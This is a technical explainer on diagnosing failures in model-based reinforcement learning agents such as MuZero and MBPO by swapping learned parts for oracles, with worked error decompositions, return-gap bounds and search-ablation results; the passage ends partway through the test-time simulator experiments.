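# Oracle substitution and component-swap ablations in model-based reinforcement learning agents

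## Model-based agents and their replaceable parts

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. A model-based agent also learns to predict the consequences of its actions, and it uses those predictions to plan or train. It has several learned parts: one predicts how the situation will change, another predicts the reward, and a third estimates how much reward will come later. When the agent fails, researchers can look for the faulty part by replacing one part at a time and measuring what changes.

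In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) trained agents to play Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pac-Man in which the player eats food in a maze and avoids ghosts. Some agents trained on only five mazes and played badly on mazes they had not seen. Suppose one of these agents turns into a dead end and a ghost catches it. Any of four errors could have caused this, and the score would be the same for each. The agent may have predicted that it could move through the wall. It may have predicted the movement correctly but expected food in a corridor that has none. It may have got both right but overvalued that corner of the maze because similar corners were safe in the five training mazes. Or the predictions may all have been good enough, but the search that compares possible moves never tried the safe turn.

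### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually describe this kind of task as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition distribution p(s′ | s, a), a reward function r(s, a), a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The transition distribution gives the probability of arriving in state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In Minipacman, the state is the layout of the maze and the positions of the player, the food and the ghosts, and the agent has five actions. The ghosts move partly at random, so the same action in the same state can have different outcomes.

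The return is the sum of all rewards from some moment on, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Hamrick and colleagues set γ to 0.97 in Minipacman, so a reward 23 steps away counts for about half as much as a reward now.

A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the agent's goal is a policy with the highest expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows the policy from there on. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and follows the policy afterwards. The name "value function" covers both. One equation connects them with the rewards and transitions:

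Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Here E[V(s′)] is the value of the next state, averaged over the states that might follow. A model-based agent does not know the terms on the right, so it replaces each with a learned estimate. If its estimate of Q for the dead end is five points too high, the error may come from a wrong reward, a wrong next state, or a wrong value for the right next state, and we cannot tell which from the sum alone.

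### The learned parts and the planner

The transition model (many papers say "dynamics model") approximates p(s′ | s, a). Some transition models output a single next state and others a probability distribution over next states. The reward predictor approximates r(s, a). Most agents also have a policy network, and agents that take screen images as input need an encoder to turn them into an internal state. Unlike these parts, the planner is not learned. It is an ordinary algorithm that runs the learned parts many times and compares the results.

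The table shows where each part is in MuZero, which searches before every move, and in MBPO, which uses its model only for training.

| Part | Input | Output | In MuZero | In MBPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Past observations | Internal state | Function h | None |
| Transition model | State and action | Next state | Function g | Ensemble of seven networks |
| Reward predictor | State and action | Immediate reward | Function g | Same ensemble |
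| Value function | State, or state and action | Expected return | Function f | Two critics |
| Policy | State | Action probabilities | Function f (the "policy prior") | Actor |
| Planner | Current state and the learned parts | An action or training targets | Monte Carlo tree search | None when acting; short model rollouts in training |

A model-predictive controller plans by proposing many sequences of T actions from the current state, running each through the transition model, and picking the one with the highest total predicted reward. The agent takes the first action, observes the new state, and plans again. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) uses a controller that searches with the cross-entropy method, which samples sequences at random, keeps the best few, samples new ones close to those, and repeats. Basic model-predictive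 control has no value function, so rewards more than T steps ahead don't affect which sequence it picks.

Model-predictive control plans when the agent chooses an action. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, contrasts this decision-time planning with background planning, in which the agent uses its model to improve a policy and can then act from the policy alone. MuZero does both, while MBPO does only background planning.

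### MuZero

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) introduced DeepMind's MuZero. The agent learns games without access to their rules and consists of three functions.

- The encoder h turns past observations into an internal state, s⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ). For Atari video games its input is the last 32 screen images and the actions that led to them.
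- The function g takes an internal state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next internal state, (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ). It is the transition model and the reward predictor in one.
- The function f takes an internal state and returns action probabilities and a value, (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ). The action probabilities are the policy prior.

The index k counts imagined steps. By applying g repeatedly, the agent can follow a line of play without interacting with the real game. The internal states need not resemble real game states, which makes MuZero an example of a value-equivalent model.

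The planner is Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree with s⁰ at the root and candidate actions as branches. For every action a at every node s, it keeps a visit count N(s, a) and the average return so far Q(s, a), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. It runs 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in board games, each with three stages.

The first stage is selection. The simulation walks down from the root, and at each node it takes the action with the highest score:

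Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

P(s, a) is the policy prior, N(s) is the total number of visits to all actions at the node, and c is close to 1.25 for searches of this size. The score is high for actions that have done well so far and for actions with a high prior probability and few visits. Suppose the search has visited "left" eight times with an average value of 0.5 and "right" once with an average value of 0.4. If the prior probabilities are 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, the scores are 0.88 and 0.59, and the search goes left again. If both prior probabilities are 0.5, the scores are 0.71 and 1.34, and the search goes right. A poor policy prior can therefore keep the search away from a good action even if the transition model is perfect.

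Expansion begins when the simulation reaches an untried action. The search calls g once for the reward and the new internal state, calls f once for the action probabilities and the value of that state, and adds the state to the tree. In the backup stage, the search adds the discounted rewards along the path to the discounted value of the new node and averages the total into Q for every action on the path. The value function alone accounts for everything beyond the new node, because the search does not play the game out to the end.

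After the last simulation, the agent converts the visit counts at the root into the search policy. At the standard setting, an action with half of the visits gets a probability of one half. The agent draws its move from this policy. It stores the game in a replay buffer, along with the search policy and the search's value estimate at each move.

Training uses these records. The agent takes a stretch of a stored game, encodes its first position, and applies g five times with the actions that it really took. At each step it compares three outputs with three targets. The predicted reward should match the observed reward, and the policy prior should match the search policy. The predicted value should match the rewards of the next n steps (ten in Atari) plus the search's value estimate ν at the end of them:

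z = u₁ + γu₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹uₙ + γⁿν

Training uses the errors to adjust h, g and f together, which makes it harder to find a faulty part. The internal state has no target of its own, so training provides no separate measure of how good the transition half of g is. And since the search supplies the policy targets and helps to form the value targets, an error in g during training can lead to errors in f.

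MuZero's predecessor AlphaZero ran a similar search on a real simulator of the game. The simulator computed the next position, listed the legal moves at each node, and detected the end of the game. MuZero uses its networks for all three functions, except that it rules out illegal moves at the root. A researcher who gives MuZero the true simulator has to decide which of these functions to restore.

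### MBPO and soft actor-critic

Dyna-style agents train their policy or value function on transitions that their own model generates. The name comes from Dyna, an architecture that Richard Sutton proposed around 1990. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, introduced a widely used example, model-based policy optimization (MBPO), for control tasks such as making a simulated robot run. Its training loop has four steps:

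1. Train the model on all real transitions collected so far, which sit in an environment buffer.
2. Take one action in the real environment and add the result to that buffer.
3. Draw states at random from the buffer. From each one, run the current policy inside the model for k steps, and put the imagined transitions into a second buffer.
4. Update the policy and the value function on the imagined transitions.

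The agent repeats steps 2 to 4 a thousand times before it retrains the model. For every real step, it generates 400 rollouts and makes 20 to 40 updates. The rollout length k ranges from 1 to 25, depending on the task and the stage of training. Rollouts are this short because errors accumulate with each step, and a new rollout from a real state starts without that accumulated error.

The model is an ensemble of seven networks, each trained on its own random resample of the data. Given a state and an action, each network outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution over the next state and the reward. At every step of a rollout, the agent picks one of the seven at random. The networks' predictions tend to differ where data are scarce, and the random choice makes it harder for the policy to exploit the mistakes of any single network.

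*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that the environment buffer is the model's training set, so it determines where the model is accurate. The buffer also supplies the start states, so it influences which situations appear in the imagined data.

Step 4 uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, set out in detail and that also works without any model. The actor is a policy network. The critics are two networks that each estimate Q(s, a). SAC adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, with a weight α (alpha), which keeps the actor from settling on one action too early. For a transition from s to s′ with action a and reward r, each critic moves towards the target

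r + γ · [Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′)]

where a′ is an action that the actor draws in s′. The actor in turn shifts probability towards actions with high Q, again with the bonus for randomness. SAC uses the lower of the two critics' estimates, since a single critic tends to err on the high side.

In MBPO, the r and s′ in this target come mostly from the model. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, put the share of imagined transitions in a training batch at about 95 percent. Without any imagined transitions, MBPO reduces to plain SAC. After training, the actor chooses every action without the model. Replacing the model with a perfect simulator would therefore change nothing in a trained MBPO agent, whereas in MuZero it could change the next move.

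### Off-distribution failure

A situation is off-distribution if its states, actions or levels differ from those in the training data. A new maze is an example, but off-distribution situations can also arise in a familiar maze. As the policy improves, the agent reaches states that it never reached while gathering data. A planner evaluates actions that the policy would rarely take, which gives the transition model and the value function unfamiliar inputs. In a long rollout, the model's output at one step is its input at the next, so a small error can lead to a state unlike any in the data.

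Researchers often judge a transition model by its average one-step prediction error on stored data. A low error suggests that the model is accurate on those data, but it is little help in finding the cause of a failure elsewhere.

One problem is that the average weights situations by how often they occur in the data. A model that is wrong only at one kind of junction, which accounts for 2 percent of the stored steps, has an error rate of 2 percent. In a new maze where a third of all steps pass through such junctions, its error rate is 33 percent. Gaps like this are normal. Lambert and colleagues note that a model-based agent collects much of its data on the way to its goal and leaves large parts of the state space unexplored.

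Small errors can also add up to a large loss. Janner and colleagues prove a limit on how far the true return of a policy can fall below the return that the model predicts. Let ε be the model's one-step error, measured as the largest difference between the true and the predicted probability of any event, averaged over the states that the agent visits. If the policy has not changed since the agent collected its data, the shortfall is at most

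2γ · r_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest possible reward. With γ = 0.99, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 198. Yet if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can earn a return above 100, so an error of 1 percent guarantees nothing at all. This is a worst case, and Janner and colleagues themselves call the analysis pessimistic. If the policy has changed in the meantime, further terms make the limit looser still.

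Prediction error also does not measure how well a model helps the agent choose actions. Training selects the model that makes the recorded next states most probable, while the controller selects the actions with the highest predicted reward. Lambert and colleagues call this difference objective mismatch. An error about one wall next to the player can make the player lose, whereas an error about a ghost at the far end of the maze may have no effect. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the mismatch as often acceptable on a single task, where the model only has to fit the states that the current policy visits, but a serious problem once the environment changes.

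Finally, the figure measures only the transition model. The reward predictor, the value function or the search may still be at fault when the transition model is accurate, and an inaccurate transition model's errors may never have changed a decision.

Researchers therefore alter the agent and watch how its play changes. Replacing one part is called a component swap. The new part can be a retrained version, a part from another agent, or an oracle, which is a source of correct answers such as the environment's own simulator. For the agent that ran into the dead end, researchers can use the game's own code as an oracle to compute the next position, while keeping the learned value function and policy prior unchanged. They can also remove the planner and let the agent act on its policy prior alone, or retrain one part on data from the new mazes while keeping the others frozen.

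## What a component swap measures

A component swap compares two agents that differ in one part. Let J(P, R, V, planner) be the average return that an agent earns in the real environment with transition model P, reward predictor R, value function V and a planner, which here includes any policy prior that steers the search. A hat marks a learned part, and a letter without a hat stands for the truth. Headroom is the change in J when one of these arguments becomes an oracle. For the transition model it is

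J(P, R̂, V̂, planner) − J(P̂, R̂, V̂, planner)

Suppose an agent scores 50 points on new mazes, and 62 when the game's own code replaces its transition model. The 12-point gain is the transition model's headroom on those mazes, and it depends on the rest of the agent. The same swap might add 30 points with a better value function, or nothing with a planner that never tries safe turns. The game's code contains no correct planner to swap in, so researchers usually approximate one with a much larger search that uses the same learned parts.

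Headroom also depends on how J counts success. *pico-WAM* (2026), a study of planning with a small learned model, gives an example in which two models each pick a 12-step plan from the same 256 candidates. Neither plan moves the block, but one has a lower cost in the simulator because the agent ends up closer. Replacing the other model with the one that picked this plan would lower the cost without changing the success rate.

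### Test-time and training-time swaps

A test-time swap replaces one component of a trained agent and leaves the weights of its other learned components unchanged. It measures only whether that agent, as trained, would get more reward if the component were correct.

In a training-time swap, the oracle is in place while the rest of the agent is still learning, so the other parts turn out differently too. A MuZero agent that searches with the true rules during training gets better policy and value targets, plays better games, and then learns from those games. Its headroom is

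J(P, R̂′, V̂′, planner′) − J(P̂, R̂, V̂, planner)

where the primes mark parts that learned alongside the oracle. This is the total cost of having learned with a flawed transition model. It includes damage that reached the return through the value function, and a test-time swap would leave that damage in place. To separate the two routes, researchers can evaluate the new agent a second time with a learned transition model put back.

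The two kinds of swap can give completely different results. A trained MBPO agent acts without its model, so the model's test-time headroom is exactly zero, but training with true transitions could change every weight in the actor. *pico-WAM* includes an experiment of each kind. The test-time experiment keeps the learned system's candidate plans and replaces only their scores with exact ones. The training experiment adds transitions from the true simulator to the model's data, which is a partial training-time swap.

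A test-time swap is usually the more direct experiment for explaining a failure in an unfamiliar maze, because the agent has finished learning before it enters that maze. The result of a training-time swap depends on where the oracle was available. If the oracle supplied true transitions only in the five training mazes, the agent may still have a poor value function in other mazes.

### What a positive result can mean

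A positive headroom figure does not support all three conclusions that researchers may draw from it: that the part limits performance, that it is inaccurate, and that it caused a particular failure.

Headroom measures how much the agent's average return in the tested situations would rise if one component were correct and everything else stayed the same. It does not explain why the agent does worse in new situations than in familiar ones. Suppose an agent scores 80 in familiar mazes and 50 in new ones, and a dynamics oracle raises these scores to 90 and 60. The transition model limits performance in both, but the 30-point drop remains. Errors in the transition model could explain part of the drop only if the oracle raised the score more in the new mazes than in the familiar ones.

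Positive headroom at test time implies some inaccuracy in the learned part, provided that the oracle supplied nothing extra, such as a list of legal moves. If the learned part had produced the same outputs as the oracle, the agent would have played the same way. But headroom doesn't reliably indicate the size of the error. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) point out that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose the errors of an inaccurate one. An accurate model could therefore have more headroom than an inaccurate one.

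*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) tests this directly on models that plan in a learned internal state. The experiments used four tasks, with 256 starting positions per task and 300 candidate action sequences per position. They divided the error in the predicted end state into a central part, shared by all candidates from the same start, and a part that varies between candidates. The central part made up most of the squared error in 14 of 16 combinations of model and task. However, which correction led to better actions depended on the setting, so ranking the parts by error would sometimes have picked the wrong one to correct.

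A claim about a particular failure needs evidence from that failure. If an agent fails in 40 of 100 mazes, but in only 25 with a dynamics oracle, its average has improved, but the maze with the dead end may still be among the 25. The experimenter has to replay that maze from the same start, with the same random ghost moves, and see whether the agent escapes. Even an escape would not show that the transition model alone was at fault, since a value oracle might have saved the agent too.

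### The error in a planning score

To see how two oracles can each repair the same mistake, it helps to write out what a planner computes. Many planners look H steps ahead and add an estimate for everything after that. Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, use such a score with a learned transition model and value function, and Bhardwaj, Choudhury and Boots (2020), in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, write it with costs in place of rewards. With all parts learned, the predicted score of an action sequence a₀, …, a_{H−1} is

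Ŝ = Σ γᵗ R̂(ŝₜ, aₜ) + γᴴ V̂(ŝ_H)

where the sum runs from t = 0 to H − 1. The rollout begins in the real current state, so ŝ₀ = s₀, and each later ŝₜ comes from the learned transition model. The true score S is the same expression without hats. For simplicity, assume that each action has only one possible outcome.

The score error is Ŝ − S. Each reward term in it has the form R̂(ŝ) − R(s), leaving out the action, and here both the function and the state are wrong. To separate them, add and subtract the true reward of the predicted state:

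R̂(ŝ) − R(s) = [R̂(ŝ) − R(ŝ)] + [R(ŝ) − R(s)]

The first bracket is the reward predictor's error at the predicted state. The second is the effect of having reached the wrong state. But adding and subtracting the learned reward of the true state is just as valid:

R̂(ŝ) − R(s) = [R̂(s) − R(s)] + [R̂(ŝ) − R̂(s)]

Now the first bracket is the reward predictor's error at the true state, and the effect of the wrong state passes through the learned reward function. Value errors split in the same two ways. Over the whole score, this gives two complete accounts of one error:

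| Term | Errors measured at predicted states | Errors measured at true states |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Σ γᵗ [R̂(ŝₜ) − R(ŝₜ)] | Σ γᵗ [R̂(sₜ) − R(sₜ)] |
| Value | γᴴ [V̂(ŝ_H) − V(ŝ_H)] | γᴴ [V̂(s_H) − V(s_H)] |
| Dynamics | Σ γᵗ [R(ŝₜ) − R(sₜ)] + γᴴ [V(ŝ_H) − V(s_H)] | Σ γᵗ [R̂(ŝₜ) − R̂(sₜ)] + γᴴ [V̂(ŝ_H) − V̂(s_H)] |

Each column adds up to Ŝ − S, so the algebra gives no reason to prefer one. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) measures reward error at predicted states. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) does so in one proof and uses true states in another. If errors are measured at predicted states, a proof must assume that the true reward changes smoothly from state to state. If they are measured at true states, it must assume this of the learned reward instead.

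A one-step example shows how much the two accounts can differ. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and all real and predicted rewards are zero. The true next state has a true value of 2 and a learned value of 3. The transition model predicts a different state, which has a true value of 5 and a learned value of 10. The predicted score is 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the true score is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so the total error is 7.2.

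At predicted states, the value error is 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 4.5 and the dynamics error is 0.9 × (5 − 2) = 2.7, so the value function appears to be the larger source of error. At true states, the value error is 0.9 × (3 − 2) = 0.9 and the dynamics error is 0.9 × (10 − 3) = 6.3, so the transition model appears to be by far the larger source. The next table shows the effect of the oracles.

| Parts in use | Score | Remaining error | Error removed |
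|---|---|---|---|
| Both learned | 9.0 | 7.2 | – |
| True transitions, learned value | 2.7 | 0.9 | 6.3 |
| Learned transitions, true value | 4.5 | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| Both true | 1.8 | 0 | 7.2 |

A dynamics oracle removes 6.3, which is the dynamics error measured at true states, because the learned value function now receives the true state. A value oracle removes 4.5, which is the value error measured at predicted states, because the transition model still leads to the wrong state. The two sum to 10.8, which is 3.6 more than the total error, because the learned value is 5 points too high in the wrong state and only 1 point too high in the right one. The 4 extra points, worth 3.6 after discounting, appear only when both the transition model and the value function are wrong, so either oracle removes them and the sum counts them twice. Researchers measure this interaction with factorial designs and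 use Shapley values to divide it between the parts.

Errors can also cancel. If the learned value of the predicted state were 2 instead of 10, the predicted score would be right even though the dynamics model and the value function are both wrong. A value oracle would then create an error of 2.7, and a dynamics oracle would create an error of 0.9. In an agent like this, replacing a faulty part with a perfect one can lower the return, which makes that part's headroom negative.

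### When an error changes the return

The planner uses scores only to choose between actions. If every candidate's score is 7.2 too high, the planner makes the same choice as it would with perfect scores. An error affects the agent's return only when it changes which action the agent takes.

Call the action in the example A, and give the agent one alternative, B, whose score is correct whichever oracle is in use. The agent believes that A is worth 9, but its true score is 1.8. Assume that the true scores are what the agent will really earn. What the oracles gain then depends on B:

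| True score of B | Loss of the unmodified agent | Gain from dynamics oracle | Gain from value oracle | Gain from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 4.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 2.2 |
| 5.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 10.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score errors are the same in every row. If B is worth 1, the agent is right to choose A, even though its scores are wrong. If B is worth 10, the agent chooses B despite A's inflated score. If B is worth 5, either oracle alone removes the whole loss, so each part has a headroom of 3.2, although one oracle removes more error than the other. If B is worth 2.5, neither part has any headroom, and an experimenter who swapped only one part at a time would conclude that neither was at fault.

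The action gap is the difference between the true scores of the best and second-best actions. If no estimated score is off by more than e, a planner that picks the action with the highest estimate loses at most 2e, because the best action can be underestimated by e and the chosen one overestimated by e. If the gap is larger than 2e, the planner picks the best action and loses nothing. *World Action Planner* (2026) uses this argument for a robot planner that predicts the outcomes of several candidate actions and has a separate model rank them. The paper's bound on the loss is twice the largest effect of the prediction error, plus a term for ranking errors. This bound covers only the choice among the candidates, not the loss from a search that finds no good ones.

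When the gap between two actions' values is small, an agent can easily choose the worse one, but it loses little by doing so. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains that noise in the estimated values does serious harm only when it is about as large as the gap and neither is small. Kolomeytsev (2026) quantifies this in *A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* for the one-step score R̂ + γV(P̂). If states with small gaps are rare enough, the loss from wrong actions shrinks faster than the score error. In one standard case, where the share of states with a gap below a small threshold is proportional to that threshold, halving the score error cuts the upper bound on the average loss to a quarter.

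Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built a gridworld in which they knew which features of the state affected decisions, and paired 55 transition models with the same planner. Planning success correlated only weakly with total prediction error (rank correlation −0.25) but strongly with error on the relevant features (−0.84). Two models whose total errors differed by 1 percent had success rates of 97 and 37 percent. Changing the task could also reverse the ranking of models with equal total error. In most environments, nobody can list the relevant features in advance, but a component swap doesn't need such a list because the planner's own decisions determine which errors count.

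Better scores do not always give better plans, however. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* replaced one model's predicted end states with encodings of the real ones. This raised the rank correlation between the model's ordering of the candidates and the true ordering from 0.464 to 0.975 on a reaching task, and from 0.193 to 0.631 on a block-pushing task. These figures are for a fixed list of candidates, whereas a real search uses the scores to generate new ones. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) trained two new scorers that ranked fixed candidates better than the planner's own score did, but neither raised the success rate. To measure how much better scoring could improve planning, an experimenter therefore has to run the whole planner with the oracle in place.

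Dyna-style agents have no planning score when they act, but a similar rule holds for their training. Timor and colleagues analyse REINFORCE, a basic method that shifts a policy towards actions with high returns. Random zero-average noise in the rewards makes the updates less steady but leaves their average direction correct, whereas a systematic bias can turn them in the wrong direction, however many rollouts the agent averages over. A bias that adds the same amount to every reward does not change the average update when episodes have a fixed length, because it favours no policy over another.

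### Bounds on the return gap

A mathematical bound can give an upper limit on the loss from value-function errors without a swap. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) restates one by Singh and Yee for agents that look one step ahead with correct transitions and rewards. If the learned value function is never off by more than ε, the agent loses at most 2γε / (1 − γ) compared with the best possible policy. At γ = 0.99, that is 198ε.

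Sikchi and colleagues extend this to planners that look H steps ahead with a learned transition model. Their bound has separate terms for errors in the transition model, errors in the value function and the planner's failure to find the best-scoring sequence. The value term is 2γᴴε / (1 − γᴴ). With γ = 0.99, it falls from 198ε at one step to about 19ε at ten steps and 3ε at fifty, but the transition model's error accumulates over more steps. Bhardwaj and colleagues find the same trade-off, but they use one number to bound both transition and cost errors, so their bound cannot separate the two.

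Two results from 2026 do separate them. Timor and colleagues consider one fixed policy π and compare its return in the real environment with its return in the learned model. They assume deterministic transitions and use worst-case errors. ε_rew is the largest reward error for any state and action, and ε_dyn is the largest distance between a predicted and a true next state. They also need Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function's output can change: if L_r = 2, then moving the input by one unit changes the reward by at most two. With such constants for the transitions (L_f), the rewards (L_r) and the policy (L_π), the difference between the two returns is at most

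ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γL_r(1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γL_f(1 + L_π))]

In the reward term, an error of ε_rew at every step adds up to ε_rew / (1 − γ). The dynamics term is larger because an error in one step carries over to the next. The policy then reacts to the wrong state with a different action, which moves the imagined path further from the real one. The bound holds only under the strong condition that γL_f(1 + L_π) is below 1, so that discounting outweighs this growth. With γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and the other two constants at 1, reward error has a weight of 10 and dynamics error a weight of 180. If L_f rises to 0.56, the bound no longer applies.

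Song and Cai study graph world models, which predict how a network of nodes and links will change, for example the tools and tasks in a software system. In an appendix, they give a bound for learned models in general. It compares the predicted and the true return of one fixed sequence of H actions. Let ε_F be the largest one-step error of the transition model, ε_R the largest error of the reward predictor, and L_R the Lipschitz constant of the learned reward. If the rollout starts from the correct state, there is no discounting, and the transition model neither shrinks nor amplifies existing errors, the two returns differ by at most

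L_R · ε_F · H(H − 1) / 2 + ε_R · H

The state error can be ε_F after one step, 2ε_F after two steps, and so on, so its sum grows with the square of the horizon H. The sum of the reward errors grows only linearly. With both errors at 0.01 and L_R = 1, the dynamics term is 0.45 and the reward term 0.1 at ten steps. At a hundred steps they are 49.5 and 1. If the model shrinks existing errors, the dynamics term instead grows only linearly in the long run, and if it amplifies them, the term grows exponentially. *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies* (2019) already has a bound with the same factor H(H − 1) / 2.

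These formulas limit how large each component's contribution to a failure could be, but the real contributions may be much smaller. They therefore don't show that 98 percent of a failure at a hundred steps comes from the transition model. Timor and colleagues checked their bound on 525 test problems. It held every time, but at the median it was about 65 times larger than the real difference in returns. The median factor was 29 on one group of problems and 286 on the other, and in a few cases the bound was almost exact. If the two terms overestimate by such different amounts, the component with the larger term may not be the one that does more harm.

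In the graph experiments, for example, Song and Cai compute an amplification factor for each type of network, which limits how much an error can grow per step. The factor was 8.7 for simple chains and 225 for networks with every pair of nodes connected. After 32 steps, the median squared error was 0.0005 on the chains and 0.00017 on the fully connected networks, the lowest of all seven types. Errors did tend to grow faster across their runs when the factor was larger, but using the factor to predict the least accurate network would have given the wrong answer.

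Both 2026 formulas also keep the behaviour fixed, as one policy or one action sequence, and bound the model's error in predicting its return, whereas headroom compares the real returns of two agents that may behave differently. A model can be wrong by 100 points about every policy's return and still rank the policies correctly. Because each bound adds up absolute errors, it also can't account for errors that cancel, or for the 3.6 points in the example that either oracle can remove.

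Timor and colleagues also used their bound to work out how to divide a data budget between transition samples and reward samples. With the Lipschitz constants in the formula, the predicted ratio was too large by a median factor of about 1,968 on 30 test problems. On 18 others, they replaced the constants with measured sensitivities, and the median prediction was off by about 5 percent. They measured each sensitivity with a small component swap. They moved the true transition function slightly towards the learned one, left the rewards alone, and recorded how much the policy's return changed, then did the same for the reward function.

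## Removing search from MuZero and giving it the true simulator

MuZero searches both during training and before every move, and researchers can remove either use of search. They can also keep the search and replace its learned model with the real game. The original MuZero paper includes an early comparison of this second kind. Schrittwieser and colleagues let trained agents search for up to ten seconds per move in Go, about a hundred times as long as in training, and MuZero with its learned model matched AlphaZero with a perfect simulator. But AlphaZero had also learned its policy prior and value function with the simulator, so the two agents differed in more than the model. Hamrick and colleagues (ICLR 2021) instead put the simulator into MuZero agents that had already been trained. They also trained agents with parts of the search removed.

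The experiments used eight tasks. Three are simulated physics problems from the DeepMind Control Suite. The agent swings up and balances a double pendulum in Acrobot, makes a two-dimensional animal run in Cheetah, and makes a human figure stand up in Humanoid. Hero and Ms. Pacman are Atari games, and Minipacman is the small maze game from the earlier examples. In Sokoban the agent pushes boxes onto targets, and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The last task is Go on a 9×9 board against Pachi, a program that plays at a strong amateur level. The standard search used 10 simulations per move in Minipacman, 25 in Sokoban, 150 in Go and 50 in the other tasks.

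### Where the search helps

MuZero uses search to compute training targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions at test time. Hamrick and colleagues built variants that don't use search for one or more of these purposes. They rescaled the scores on each task so that an untrained agent scores 0 and full MuZero scores 100.

| Variant | Search behind the training targets | Actions in training | Actions at test time | Median score |
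|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step deep | Policy prior | Policy prior | 46.7 |
| Learn | Full depth | Policy prior | Policy prior | 68.5 |
| Data | One step deep | Full search | Policy prior | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full depth | Full search | Policy prior | 90.3 |
| Full MuZero | Full depth | Full search | Full search | 100 |

One-Step is close to an agent without a model. Deeper search for the targets raises the median by 21.8 points over One-Step, search during data collection raises it by 20.0, and both together raise it by 43.6. The combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains, and a statistical test on all the runs found no significant interaction. However, One-Step's model was trained to predict only one step ahead, while the other variants' models were trained to predict five, so some of One-Step's lower median may come from how its model was trained rather than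 from the shallow search.

Learn+Data and full MuZero train the same way and differ only in how they act after training, so the increase from 90.3 to 100 measures what the planner adds to a trained agent. All the other comparisons swap components during training.

The medians hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data | Loss without search at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
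| Acrobot | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| Cheetah | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| Humanoid | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| Sokoban | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |

An agent trained with search keeps at least 87 percent of its score in six tasks when it acts on the policy prior alone, but not in Acrobot or Go. Without search at test time, its win rate against Pachi in Go fell from 72 to 40 percent. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that planning helps mainly by giving the policy better targets to learn from. By the end of training, the policy prior in most tasks already favors the actions that search would choose. Schrittwieser and colleagues had seen the same in Atari, where MuZero played well with a single simulation per move.

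The learning targets can matter a lot. In Sokoban, the Data agents collected their experience with full search but learned from one-step targets, and they did no better than an untrained agent. In Acrobot, the Learn agents made no progress. The transition model seems to have been part of the problem, because the same variant earned reward once Hamrick and colleagues added a loss that trained the internal states to predict the agent's observations. On the other four tasks where they tried this loss, final scores hardly changed.

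Deep search was often unnecessary even for learning. The team varied the maximum depth of the search tree during training, then tested the policy prior alone. A limit of two steps was enough for reasonable play even in Sokoban and Go. Greater depth consistently raised scores in Go (rank correlation 0.96 between depth and score) and lowered them in Minipacman (−0.88). The number of simulations had a stronger effect. Scores rose at first as simulations were added, but in most tasks too many made the policy worse.

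### The simulator inside a finished agent

For the test-time swaps, Hamrick and colleagues took the fully trained agents for every task except Go and changed only the search.

The first experiment kept the learned model and increased the number of simulations. Search at the standard setting scored a median of 7.4 points more than no search. Further simulations helped in Acrobot and Sokoban, but at 625 simulations the median score across tasks was a few points lower than at the standard setting, probably because a larger search follows longer imagined paths, on which the model's errors accumulate. In the original MuZero experiments on all 57 Atari games, the average score levelled off at around 100 simulations.

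Next they ran the same search on the environment's own simulator. The simulator replaced both outputs of MuZero's function g, the next state and the reward, so the experiment measures a joint headroom,

J(P, R, V̂, planner) − J(P̂, R̂, V̂, planner)

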